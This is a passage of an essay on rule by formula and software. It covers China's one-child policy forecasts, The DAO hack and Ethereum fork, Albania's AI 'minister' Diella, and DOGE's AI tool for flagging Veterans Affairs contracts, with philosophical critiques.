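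Song's group forecast China's population for a hundred years at different numbers of children per woman. A government could control this variable more easily than the total number of births, because officials could tell each couple how many children to have. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Yong Cai, 2015) reports that the group considered 700 million or fewer the best population for China in about 2080, when the country already had nearly a billion people. The group claimed that women would have to average closer to one child than two to reach that target.

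To arrive at the 700 million, somebody had to estimate how much food, water and industry China would have in a century, and decide how much families at the time should give up for people who would be alive then. The equations could not produce either answer, just as Soviet planners could not use Kantorovich's method to work out how much a tractor was worth.

### Three children, two or one

Small differences in family size have large effects after two generations. In an imaginary village, 50 women and 50 men, all aged 25, have their children now, and those children have theirs at 25. Half the children are girls, and everybody lives to at least 75. After fifty years the first generation has retired, and the children and grandchildren are of working age.

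| Children per woman | Children | Grandchildren | Workers for each retired person after fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 225 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 0.75 |

With three children per woman, the village has nine times as many grandchildren as with one. But with one child per woman, 75 workers have to support 100 old people, which is the problem the Dutch mathematicians had tried to prevent. Song's colleagues knew about ageing too. Tian Xueyuan, an economist in the group, published an article on it in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, in March 1980.

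The projection that alarmed people assumed three children per woman. The group calculated that at that rate China would have more than 3 billion people by 2050 and 4.26 billion by 2080. Simple arithmetic gives a similar number. Each generation is one and a half times as large as the last, and a century has about four generations. Since 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 5, a billion people become about five billion. The group's figure is lower because some people die young and many mothers are older than 25.

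The computer was more useful for showing the effects of China's age structure. The country had so many young people that its population would keep growing for decades even if each couple had only two children. But the frightening forecast depended on women having three children each for another hundred years, and they were already having fewer. Whyte, Wang and Cai put fertility at almost six children per woman around 1970 and 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade. Yi Fuxian, a longtime critic of the policy, argued in the Taipei Times (2023) that without any restrictions the population would have peaked at about 1.6 billion. His figure is also an estimate, but it allows for changes in behaviour.

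### Greenhalgh's account

Susan Greenhalgh, an American anthropologist, made Song famous outside China. Her *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003) traced the policy's core ideas to Western science. Most Americans had seen the policy only as the work of a repressive communist government. Her *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) argued that Song had "boldly and arbitrarily" modified the Club of Rome's work, redefined China's population problem and persuaded the country's leaders that his solution was the only one.

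Greenhalgh begins her explanation of why China's leaders listened to Song with the politics of the time. The Cultural Revolution had discredited the Party's old way of governing, and Deng Xiaoping's leadership was promising prosperity through science. A review of her 2008 book *Just One Child* quotes her view that embracing science was "politically essential to the regime's survival". Song could offer computers, equations, the prestige of the missile programme and the language of a coming crisis, while his rivals relied mostly on words and hand calculations.

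Liang thinks Greenhalgh's conclusion is wrong, but he supplies some of the best evidence for this part of it. In November 1978 the organisers of the first national conference on population theory let Li Guangyuan listen but would not make him a delegate or give him the papers, because they could not see why a mathematical engineer was there. At the second conference, in Chengdu in December 1979, Li announced that his group's computer could print a hundred-year forecast in less than an hour. Liang, who was in the hall, recalls that Li Guangyuan "conquered" everyone there. Li Xiuzhen, who ran the government's birth-planning office, listened from the platform with visible delight.

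Song began sending reports to officials at about the same time. On 14 February 1980 the Beijing newspapers reported the forecasts, and on 7 March the *People's Daily* published an article by Song, Tian, Li and their colleague Yu Jingyuan. The Party's open letter of 25 September asked members of the Party and its youth league to have only one child.

Milder proposals were available. In March 1979, Liu Zheng, Wu Cangping and Lin Fude of People's University finished a report that recommended banning third children and encouraging couples to stop at one, without opposing a second. They published it as *Five recommendations for controlling population growth in China* (1980). They wanted to combine political education with economic measures, and to coordinate birth planning with jobs, wages, food rations and support for the elderly. Other researchers later calculated that a limit of two children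 with a long gap between them could have brought fertility down to about the level at which a population replaces itself. According to Greenhalgh, Song's forecasts made such compromises look inadequate.

### People are not missile fins

A missile's fins respond to its guidance system, but couples may refuse, hide a pregnancy or marry sooner. Local officials tried to make them comply. In 1983, the worst year, doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations. Liang describes officials who led away farmers' oxen, tore down their houses and escorted groups of people to operations, including some whose health made surgery unsafe. A model of ages and birth rates doesn't measure these harms, so it can't distinguish a plan that reached its target through forced abortions from one that reached it through persuasion.

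The model was missing important behaviour even as a forecast of births. Many families wanted a son, and if they could have only one child, some made sure that it was a boy. *The Social and Sociological Consequences of China's One-Child Policy* (Cai and Wang, 2021) treats the resulting surplus of boys as one of the policy's two main demographic effects, along with rapid ageing. Other families concealed their children. The Hoover Institution cites United Nations estimates that the 2010 census missed about 30 million people, and may have missed more than a quarter of girls under 15. As in Soviet planning, officials needed accurate figures from people who had good reasons to falsify them.

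The government also undermined its own effort to lower the birth rate. Its campaign of the 1970s had made people marry late, but a new marriage law in 1980 made it easier to marry younger, and the average age at first marriage fell by about two years. Fertility rose again in 1981 and 1982, then fluctuated until it began a lasting fall towards the end of the 1980s.

The open letter had said that a different policy might be possible in thirty years, once the pressure of population growth had eased. Song's group did not foresee how much city life and rising incomes would reduce births without government orders, or how thoroughly people would come to prefer small families. All couples have been allowed a second child since 2016, and the government now asks for three, but women are having about one. In 2010 Song still thought his judgement had been right, and expected the population to start shrinking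 after 2035, but it started shrinking in 2022. The latest United Nations projection reported by Scientific American is 770 million people in 2100, close to the number Song's group once thought ideal. Many people in China now regard that prospect as a crisis, which illustrates Wiener's warning that even a well-stated objective goes out of date.

The government's claim that the policy prevented 400 million births rests on another forecast. Whyte, Wang and Cai traced the number to a study that drew a straight line through birth rates from 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998 and counted the gap between the line and the actual births. The study put the number of births prevented since 1970 at 338 million, but the one-child policy did not yet exist in 1970. Officials later moved the starting date to 1980 and raised the total. In sixteen countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory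 limits, birth rates fell much faster than the line.

### What the leaders had already decided

Whyte, Wang and Cai think that accounts of the policy exaggerate the scientists' role. In their view, Party leaders wanted faster growth in income per person and were considering a one-child limit in 1978, before Song had any forecasts to show them. In a related article in *Population, Policy, and Politics*, Wang, Cai and Gu (2013) write that the idea "came from leaders within the Party, not from scientists" (quoted in Wikipedia's *One-child policy*). The dates in Liang's essay support this account.

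| Date | Party and government | Song's group |
|---|---|---|
| February 1978 | Premier Hua Guofeng promises to cut population growth below 1 per cent a year within three years | |
| June–October 1978 | Vice-premier Chen Muhua's birth-planning group proposes "best one, at most two" children, and the Party centre approves | Song brings papers back from Europe during the year |
| January 1979 | A national meeting calls for economic penalties on couples who have a second child | Li is collecting data and writing programs |
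| July–August 1979 | Chen publicly promotes one child per couple | |
| December 1979 | Chen drops "at most two" | Li presents the forecasts in Chengdu |
| February–March 1980 | | National newspapers publish the forecasts |
| September 1980 | The Party issues its open letter | |

Officials used coercion before the one-child policy began. In the 1970s they monitored women's menstrual cycles, pressed women to have abortions and threatened to deny registration to extra babies. At least 70 per cent of the fall in fertility since 1970 also came before the policy.

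This is strong evidence that Song did not originate the policy, but he may still have influenced it. Liang infers from letters of February 1980 that Chen had not noticed Song's work before then, but Li Xiuzhen, who ran Chen's office, had heard about it in detail in Chengdu two months earlier. Greenhalgh's interviews with insiders are good evidence of why the forecasts impressed people, but weaker evidence that the leaders would have chosen differently without the forecasts. The records that could settle this remain closed, and Whyte, Wang and Cai concede that the decision-making is still unclear. Liang was an eyewitness, but he opposed the policy and was recalling events thirty years later, so the printed documents he cites are better evidence than his impressions.

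The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The publisher's summary of Greenhalgh's *Just One Child* says that aerospace engineers "hijacked" policymaking, and the evidence doesn't support that word. But Greenhalgh wrote that Song's science "broke a political logjam", which is consistent with leaders already wanting a strict limit but lacking an argument to silence doubters. Whyte, in *Modifying China's One-Child Policy*, calls the forecasts "the rationale the CCP leaders were looking for" and thinks they helped sustain enforcement of the policy. Olsder, who has less at stake in the Chinese debate, believes China would have adopted some population policy without his meetings with Song, though perhaps later.

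Song and his colleagues wanted technical methods to guide the state. Wang Huanchen, another systems engineer, argued in *系统工程和人口控制* ("Systems engineering and population control") that cybernetics could serve the country by helping to control its population. But they offered these methods to the Party as a service and did not ask it to hand its decisions to a model. Song benefited from the arrangement and eventually became the senior cabinet member for science and technology.

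The policy stayed the same while the calculation behind it changed, which is the best reason to doubt that this was rule by formula. Officials first justified one child per couple as a way to get growth below 1 per cent by 1980, then to reach zero growth by 2000, and then to keep the population within 1.2 billion that year. Chen said in February 1980 that meeting this last limit required 95 per cent of urban couples and 90 per cent of rural ones to stop at one child. But according to Liang, later forecasts by Song and others, based on the 1982 census, gave only 1.06 billion people in 2000 under a one-child rule, so farmers could have had two children each without breaking the limit. The formula gave authority to a decision that Party leaders had made and their officials enforced. Farmers' resistance led the leaders to relax the rule for much of the countryside in 1984, usually to allow a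 second child if the first was a girl.

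## Blockchain code in place of officials: The DAO in 2016

China's missile engineers offered their methods to a powerful state, but from the 1990s other technologists hoped that software would make the state less necessary. They distrusted officials, courts and banks because officials can take bribes, courts may take years and banks can freeze accounts. They thought a program would apply the same rule to everybody and carry it out automatically. These programmers wanted as little government as possible, whereas Howard Scott, who had also disliked money and politicians, wanted one government to run the whole continent.

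### Contracts that carry themselves out

Nick Szabo, an American computer scientist, named the idea the "smart contract". His *Smart Contracts* (1996) is a partial rewrite of an article for *Extropy*, a futurist magazine whose mixture of free-market politics and faith in technology resembled what critics had just named the Californian Ideology. Szabo noted that people have traditionally seen enforcing contracts as a basic function of government. In *The Idea of Smart Contracts* (1997), he proposed building the terms into hardware and software so that breaking them would be expensive. He called the vending machine a primitive ancestor of the smart contract. It releases the chocolate only after the buyer has paid, so the buyer doesn't have to trust a shopkeeper and neither side needs a court.

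Blockchains later let programmers use code in place of officials to manage money. A blockchain is a list of transactions that many computers, rather than a bank, keep in identical copies. Some of their operators, called miners, gather new transactions into blocks, and the other computers accept a block only if it follows the rules in their software. Each block contains a number calculated from the contents of the previous block, so if someone alters an old payment, the number in the next block no longer matches. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, used a blockchain to run a currency. Ethereum, which started in 2015 and has a currency called ether, also lets people put programs on the blockchain. Such a program, now called a smart contract, can hold ether and pay it out under conditions that its author wrote in advance.

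Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's founder, described a simple smart contract in the Ethereum Foundation's *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (2014). A customer hires a builder to make a website, and the program holds the fee. If the builder says the site is finished and the customer agrees, the program pays the builder. If the customer disagrees, a human judge decides after seven days. Buterin needed the judge because a program can record a message but can't assess the quality of a website.

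A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its rules and funds in smart contracts. Its members usually hold tradable tokens and vote in proportion to the number they hold.

### "Code is law"

The most famous DAO was an investment fund called The DAO. Its promoters advertised it with the slogan "code is law", as Hinkes (2021) reports in *The Limits of Code Deference*. The phrase came from Lawrence Lessig, a law professor then at Harvard, who had meant it as a warning.

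The essay *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000) argued that software and hardware regulate what people can do online, much as laws do elsewhere. For example, programmers who have to keep children off a website could use a certificate that proves only that the visitor is an adult, or one that also reveals the visitor's name, address and profession. Only the first protects privacy, and most visitors will never know that somebody made a choice. Lessig rejected the view, common at the time, that the internet would stay free if governments left it alone. He wrote that "when government steps aside, it's not as if nothing takes its place", because programmers and the companies that pay them then set the rules. He wanted the public to examine code as critically as it examines the laws of Congress.

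Lessig had observed that code constrains people whether or not it is fair. From this, blockchain enthusiasts concluded that whatever the code does ought to stand. Under this principle, as Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024) explain it, a person who exploits faulty software breaks no law. Hinkes calls this "code deference". It leaves out Lessig's main concern about who writes the code and whether everyone else has a say in it.

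### A fund without managers

Christoph Jentzsch and his colleagues at the German start-up Slock.it launched The DAO in April 2016. Within about a month it had attracted roughly $150 million in ether, and it ended up with more than 18,000 investors. It had no employees, and its promoters did not register it as a company anywhere. It worked as follows:

1. An investor sends ether to the smart contract and receives tokens. Nobody asks for a name.
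2. Token holders vote on which projects to fund and on other important matters, including upgrades to the code.
3. The smart contract counts the votes and pays out the ether.
4. An investor who wants to leave can use another part of the code to withdraw.

The investors would have chosen what to fund, and the code would have counted their votes and paid out the money. The DAO was also a private fund and made no public decisions, so it was not rule by machines in the full sense. But it tested whether rules enforced automatically by code could replace managers, lawyers and courts.

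The terms gave the code precedence over anything people said about it. No document could add to the obligations in the code, and all explanations were "merely offered for educational purposes". Most people can't read smart-contract code, so many investors must have relied on explanations that, under the terms, did not count. Hinkes adds that the promoters were inconsistent, because some of their other statements implied that investors did have legal agreements, and that nobody had to click to accept any terms before buying tokens.

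### Fifty million dollars

On 17 June 2016, an attacker began draining the fund through a flaw in the procedure for leaving it, which let a person collect the same ether repeatedly. The attacker took about $50 million. The code had done what its programmers wrote but not what they wanted, a problem Norbert Wiener had described with his example of a bottle factory. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016), posted that day, Buterin told users that Ethereum itself was safe and that the ether had gone into an offshoot of the fund. The offshoot's rules would stop the attacker from withdrawing it for about 27 days, which gave everyone else some time to debate a response.

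They could leave things as they were. The terms supported this, since the attacker had used only functions that the code contained.

Buterin's post described a way to freeze the money through a software change, known as a soft fork, under which miners would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its offshoots. The freeze would not have reversed any payment, and people could have decided later whether to return the ether, but it never took effect.

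They could also try to take the money back using the attacker's own methods. A group of friendly hackers calling themselves Robin Hood did this with partial success, according to Fortune (2016).

The last option was a hard fork, a change to the rules that is incompatible with the old software. *To fork or not to fork* (2016), by Ethereum developer Jeffrey Wilcke, explained that at block 1,920,000 the new software would move all the ether in The DAO and its offshoots into a recovery contract. Investors could then exchange every hundred tokens for one ether. The developers added one transfer that the ordinary rules would have forbidden and erased nothing from the list of transactions, so other users' payments since June remained valid. Fortune nonetheless called this a full rollback of the attacker's transactions.

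The fork took place on 20 July. In *Hard Fork Completed* (2016), Buterin reported that it had moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85 per cent of miners were working on the new version. By then investors had collected about 4.5 million ether.

### Who made the decision

Wilcke wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit behind much of the software, nor "any other single entity" could make this decision. The developers therefore polled ether owners, most of whom may not have invested in The DAO. The poll weighted votes by the amount of ether each voter owned, so someone with 10,000 ether had as much say as 10,000 people with one each. *ÆGIS* (2020), a paper on protecting smart contracts, objects that this gives tremendous power to the wealthy.

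*Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) puts the vote for the fork at 87.28 per cent. But turnout was only 4.5 per cent, a figure that Finance Magnates attributes to Buterin in *Vitalik Buterin*, so owners of roughly 4 per cent of all ether voted for the fork and owners of about 0.6 per cent voted against. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) says that a clear majority of users agreed to the fork, but the poll can't show that, because it did not count users and turnout was so low.

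The poll also settled less than a referendum would, because it determined only whether the Foundation's software would follow the fork by default, and anyone could change that setting. The developers had written the change, chosen the deadline and lobbied for the fork, so they had far more influence than an ordinary owner of ether.

The fork could succeed only if miners ran the new software, and they had a strong reason to follow each other, because coins earned on an abandoned version might be worth nothing. Members of one mining group, ethpool, voted 65 per cent against supporting the fork. Its operators announced that they would support it anyway, because the other major groups were doing so and they would not risk their members' income. The 85 per cent on the new version therefore included people who had opposed it.

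Some people refused to switch and kept running the original blockchain. Anyone who owned ether before the fork now had the same amount on both versions. On 26 July, in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016), Buterin announced that the Foundation would put its resources into the forked version, which kept the name Ethereum. He cited the poll and the number of applications that had moved. The original became Ethereum Classic, and people were still using it in November 2026.

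### Did people have to step in?

Many scholars took the fork as proof that people must rule when code produces a result they cannot accept. In *Now the Code Runs Itself*, Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues (2018) compare the fork with a dispute between two jurists of the early twentieth century. Hans Kelsen held that a law is valid if the correct procedure produced it, whatever its content. He wanted to keep private judgement out of law as far as possible, much as Saint-Simon had wanted decisions independent of all human will. Computers on a blockchain similarly accept payments that follow the rules, regardless of who is paying whom or why.

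Carl Schmitt, who later supported the Nazis, complained that a legal order like Kelsen's was a machine that "now runs by itself". He argued that legal rules assume a normal situation, that somebody has to decide when the situation is no longer normal, and that this person is the sovereign. Reijers and colleagues reject his politics but take the criticism seriously. The DAO's code had no rule for deciding that a permitted withdrawal was an emergency, so people outside the code decided. Primavera De Filippi, one of those colleagues, wrote elsewhere that the fork showed a purely trustless technology to be "nothing more than an ideal".

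The DAO case does not support Schmitt's view that emergency power is in principle unlimited. A constitution can set in advance who may use that power, for how long and under whose review. Ethereum had no such rules in July 2016, which is why so much of the power went to the people who could write and run the software.

The supporters of Ethereum Classic thought the fork had violated a principle that worked. The terms had told investors that the code was final, and it is unfair to drop such a rule once the losers are numerous and well connected. A small investor who lost a hundred dollars to a similar flaw would not have got a hard fork. If a majority can move one person's ether because it disapproves of how they got it, it can do so again, perhaps under government pressure. Ethereum Classic's survival also shows that leaving the result alone would not have destroyed the system.

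This is a reasonable argument about precedent, but it relies too much on consent. Neither the investors who agreed to the code nor the programmers who wrote it understood that it allowed this. The investors' agreement is a weak reason to hold them to a result that nobody foresaw.

Both versions of the ledger continued after the split, so each side got the rule it wanted and dissenters kept their money. Technocracy's critics would have had no such way out of the Technate. Governments can't usually offer one either, because two conflicting land registries can't both decide who lives in a house.

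Later organisations mostly tried to make such emergencies manageable. MetaCartel Ventures, for example, registered as a company in Delaware and tried to avoid the courts through a legal agreement in which members promised not to sue over what the code did, as far as the law allowed. It also treated "exceptional" results as errors and sent them to an internal dispute procedure. Hinkes thinks that no contract or code could reliably keep such cases out of court without major legal reform, though they could make suing less attractive.

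### Who holds the votes

Someone who trusts a DAO more than a government also needs to know who controls it. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined 54 DAOs whose token holders can pass their votes to a delegate, as shareholders can appoint a proxy. In the median DAO, the largest delegate held about 42 per cent of the delegated votes and the ten largest about 98 per cent. Median turnout on recent proposals was about 4.3 per cent of all tokens, close to turnout in the Ethereum poll ten years earlier.

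A vote usually counts only if a minimum number of tokens, called a quorum, takes part. In 24 of the 38 organisations where Madhwal and colleagues could make the calculation, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone, though that delegate might still lose the vote. The figures show that a very small number of people could control many of these organisations if they cooperated, but they do not show that large delegates work together.

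Some of the concentration comes from rules that organisations adopted to protect themselves. An attacker can buy tokens just before a vote, push through a harmful proposal and sell them again. To prevent this, some organisations give votes only to people who lock up their tokens. Curve, a large trading service, gives the most votes to those who lock them up for four years. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, found no such attack on any organisation in their sample that used this rule. But many holders want the income from locked tokens without the wait. They give their tokens to a company that locks them up, pays the holders most of the income and gives them a substitute token they can sell at any time. The company keeps the votes, and one such company, Convex, now has 53 per cent of the votes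 in Curve. In 39 of the 48 organisations in the study, the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power.

Many DAOs have also brought back something like officials. Madhwal and colleagues describe guardians and security councils, small groups that can pause operations or cancel a decision members have already approved. These groups can react to an attack much faster than thousands of token holders could, but members have to trust them not to misuse the power. Members can still look up most votes and payments in public records, while few bank customers can look up the decisions of their bank's board.

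## Software given official powers in Albania and the United States

In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, named Diella, an AI system with the face of a woman in folk costume, to his new cabinet. He said it would take charge of public procurement, which covers everything the state buys from private firms. That year, programmers at the US Department of Government Efficiency used AI to pick out government contracts and regulations to cancel. Their software had no official title and few people outside the government knew about it, but as far as anyone has shown, it affected many more decisions than Diella has.

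### A minister made of software

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030 and is under pressure to reduce corruption first. Rama promised that Diella would make public tenders completely free of corruption. The argument is that a program has no use for a bribe and no family to favor or protect from threats.

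There is better support for the more modest argument that software can help people find corruption. U4, a Norwegian centre that studies corruption, lists risky tenders, fake bidders and officials' conflicts of interest among the things that AI tools can detect. Software could, for example, search ten years of tenders and find two road builders who always bid against each other and take turns winning, which an investigator would then look into. Software used this way assists the investigator, whereas Rama's promise, taken literally, was rule by machines in one area of government.

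Even software that scored bids perfectly would deal with only part of the problem. Suppose a ministry wants twenty ambulances, and the official who writes the specification asks for an engine that only his cousin's firm supplies. The cousin's firm will win even though the program scores the bids correctly. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a good bid. If one firm is 10 per cent cheaper and another delivers six months sooner, the winner depends on how the rules weight price and speed.

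The government has published nothing showing that Diella has awarded a tender. Eleven months after the appointment, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) described Diella's work on tenders as something Rama expected eventually. The government had said that Diella's decisions would be auditable, but had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders. In November 2026 Rama presented a new central purchasing body that will use AI. According to the government's account of the event, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology will support every step but people will still make the decisions. Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella, though an assistant's role is much smaller than what Rama promised in 2025.

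### The Constitutional Court's ruling

The president of Albania issued two decrees that made Rama responsible for creating and running a "virtual minister" of artificial intelligence, but he never appointed Diella as a minister. When Rama presented the idea to parliament, opposition members banged on their desks and shouted until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. Diella addressed parliament during Rama's speaking time, because a decree had made it one of his responsibilities. Whoever wrote the speech responded to a legal objection with an appeal for sympathy. *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that the avatar said people had called it unconstitutional and that this had hurt.

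Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the relevant parts of the decrees. According to JavaNews.al's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026), they argued that the president had invented a new kind of ministry, given the prime minister duties found in neither the constitution nor any law, and bypassed the rules for appointing ministers.

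The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its full reasons a month later. It found that the decrees concerned one man's duties and set no general rule, so it could not review them as it would a law. The members also had no standing to bring a dispute between branches of the state, because the decrees had taken no power from them. The court also could not check whether Diella was eligible for office, because it found that there was no officeholder. In the passages quoted in Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the judges describe Diella as a program without legal capacity or rights of its own. They regarded it as a tool for processing data in procurement. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

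The decrees therefore remain in force, but the government won on grounds that mean Diella is not a minister. The court added, in a statement printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, responsibility or accountability. On that principle, if Diella ever scores a bid, a person must still award the contract and answer for the decision. The court did not say how closely that person must examine the score.

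### The inquiry into AKSHI

On 16 December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced an operation against an alleged criminal network at AKSHI, the agency that had built Diella. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports measures against eight people, including the director and her deputy, who were both soon under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some paid as cash in wine boxes. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. By mid-August 2026 the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property and cash, but prosecutors had not indicted anyone. On 26 August police arrested a businessman they had wanted for months,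 whom prosecutors consider a central figure, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026).

Some critics think Diella was part of the fraud. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle money. The evidence does not show this, because the contracts for developing Diella were not among the suspect tenders.

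But the inquiry weakens the case for Diella even if nobody stole money from that project. The people who choose a program's data and adjust its settings might take bribes even though the program does not. Bidders who used to pay the official who scored tenders would have a reason to pay the programmer instead, and a change in the software may be harder to notice than a minister's sudden wealth. A scoring program also would not have protected the entrepreneur, whose rivals allegedly pressured him rather than the people judging his bid. And the risk of prison deters at least some human ministers from taking bribes.

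### The contracts tool at Veterans Affairs

President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency, known as DOGE, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so by renaming an existing technology unit, so it was never a department in the usual sense. Under his order, its task was to modernise federal technology to make the government more efficient and productive. Elon Musk, who became its public face, promised enormous savings. Many critics thought efficiency was a pretext for dismantling agencies the administration disliked. In *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (2025), the writer Eryk Salvaggio argued that AI gave officials an excuse, because they could present a political choice as a technical result. Norbert Wiener had suspected the users of military computers of something similar.

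The best documented of DOGE's AI tools worked on contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, wrote it within days of arriving. Brandon Roberts, Vernal Coleman and Eric Umansky of the news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and explained it in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025). It worked roughly like this:

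1. The script took the text of a contract and sent the first 10,000 characters, a few pages, to a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.
2. Its instructions asked the model to describe the contract, state its value and say whether it was "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it.
3. Direct patient care was not munchable. Contracts several steps removed from care were, and so were diversity programmes and services that the department's own employees could easily provide.
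4. The script collected the answers in a list for officials to review.

The list had more than 2,000 "munchable" contracts. The model valued over a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth about $35,000. The opening pages of a contract may not contain its price, and they do not show whether a hospital has staff who could do the work instead.

The reporters found at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department had since cancelled. One paid for the maintenance of a gene-sequencing machine used to develop cancer treatments. This does not prove that the software caused the cancellation. The model may not have made a mistake either, since servicing a laboratory machine, like most medical research, is several steps removed from a patient's bedside. If cancelling that contract was wrong, the fault was in the instruction, which is the problem Wiener's bottle factory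 illustrates.

The Department of Veterans Affairs defended the exercise as common sense and said that its own employees reviewed contracts before it cancelled any. Lavingia told ProPublica that mistakes had surely been made and added, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." If the employees' reviews were as thorough as the department said, the tool only flagged contracts for them to check. But members of Congress could not get a full answer when they asked exactly which contracts the department had cancelled, so outsiders could not tell whether the tool's role was that limited.

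### A thousand rules in two weeks

DOGE also used AI on regulations, the rules that agencies write under laws passed by Congress. In July 2025 *The Washington Post* reported on a presentation that proposed eliminating about half of roughly 200,000 federal rules by January 2026. The software would compare each rule with the law it was written under and mark whatever the law did not require.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development had already used the tool on 1,083 sections of its regulations in less than two weeks, or more than a hundred every working day. *Wired* had reported in April that staff there could reject the software's suggestions but had to justify each objection. This made deletion the default, because an official who had no time to read a section properly would in effect have agreed to remove it.

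One employee told the *Post* that the software had misread the law in several places and marked correct rules as mistaken. The housing department replied that the tool was meant to add to its staff's judgement, not replace it. A White House spokesman said that the work was at an early stage and that nobody had approved a single plan.

Better software would have made fewer such mistakes, but whether a law explicitly requires a rule is an odd test for deleting it. Suppose a law says only that subsidised homes must be safe, and a regulation adds that each floor needs a smoke alarm. The law does not explicitly require the alarm, so the software could apply the test correctly and mark the rule for deletion. Whether to keep the rule is a separate question, of a kind that Congress often deliberately leaves to an agency.

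Rama, a politician who trained as a painter, made the grandest promise for a machine. The programmer Lavingia warned people not to follow the output of a tool he had written, which was one of the most consequential. Neither case fits the idea that technologists want machines to rule and politicians resist.

### Danaher's argument from opacity

Both governments could answer most of these complaints by building better software, but the philosopher John Danaher argues that accuracy would not be enough. *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) adapts David Estlund's argument against rule by the wise, that knowing better than other people does not give anyone the right to rule them. Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if the people subject to them can take part in the procedure and understand it. He adds that algorithms increasingly produce decisions in ways that people cannot follow,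 so relying on them threatens legitimacy even where the results are good.

Even if Diella could identify fraudulent bidders correctly 99 times out of 100, it might do so by combining thousands of small clues in a way that nobody could reconstruct. An honest builder who lost a contract would then learn only that the system rated the firm as suspicious, and could not dispute the evidence or correct an error. Voters could not tell whether the government was excluding its opponents. Pournaras and colleagues note that such black-box systems cannot easily explain their actions. A language model can write a plausible explanation, but that explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

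Danaher did not think there was an easy solution. Refusing to use algorithms would mean giving up real benefits, and Panagopoulou (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, finds it difficult to imagine managing complex modern societies without them. Requiring a person to review each result helps only while that person can follow the reasoning. Danaher also considered improving people's own abilities, or giving citizens their own algorithms to monitor the government, but doubted that either would be enough.

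Danaher's first premise may be too strong. Few defendants understand the statistics behind a DNA test, but courts convict people on this evidence, and most of us accept that because the defence can hire an expert to challenge it. By that standard, it is enough that someone independent can understand and challenge the decision for the person affected. This weakens Danaher's argument against systems that outsiders can inspect, but it does not help the builder in the example, because no expert could reconstruct the thousand clues either.

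The two real cases are poor tests of Danaher's argument, because neither tool was known to be accurate and the main obstacle to understanding them was secrecy. Lavingia's instructions were in plain English, and any reader could see what was wrong with them once ProPublica had them, but the companies and hospital staff affected had not had that chance. The Albanian government could publish its rules for Diella at any time. Danaher's argument still shows why correcting the errors would not have been enough. Even if the Veterans Affairs tool had worked perfectly, reading every page and finding every price, the public would have had no say in the decision that research counts for less than bedside care.

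### Sætra's limited defence

Henrik Skaug Sætra, a Norwegian political theorist, defends giving AI a larger role in government than either country attempted. In *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he supposes that AI has become better than people at forming policy, and asks whether there would still be good political reasons not to use it. He considers five objections: that human beings are political by nature, that legitimacy requires participation, that machines are not moral beings, that government must be transparent, and that it must be accountable. He concludes that these do not defeat the proposal if people keep control of society's direction and fundamental goals, can control the system, and have a backup. He thinks such a system might in theory even improve participation, because citizens could concentrate on what they want. In 2026 people were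 debating a stronger version of his question, about superintelligent rulers.

Sætra's defence does not cover either case. He assumed a very capable AI, but the Veterans Affairs tool could not reliably find a contract's price. He wanted people to set the goals, but a newly arrived engineer defined which contracts were "munchable", and nobody outside the government could comment on the definition. Albania does somewhat better because its elected parliament makes procurement law. But, as Tirana Times notes, the controls would depend heavily on AKSHI, an office under the prime minister's authority. Prosecutors accuse AKSHI's leaders of rigging tenders.

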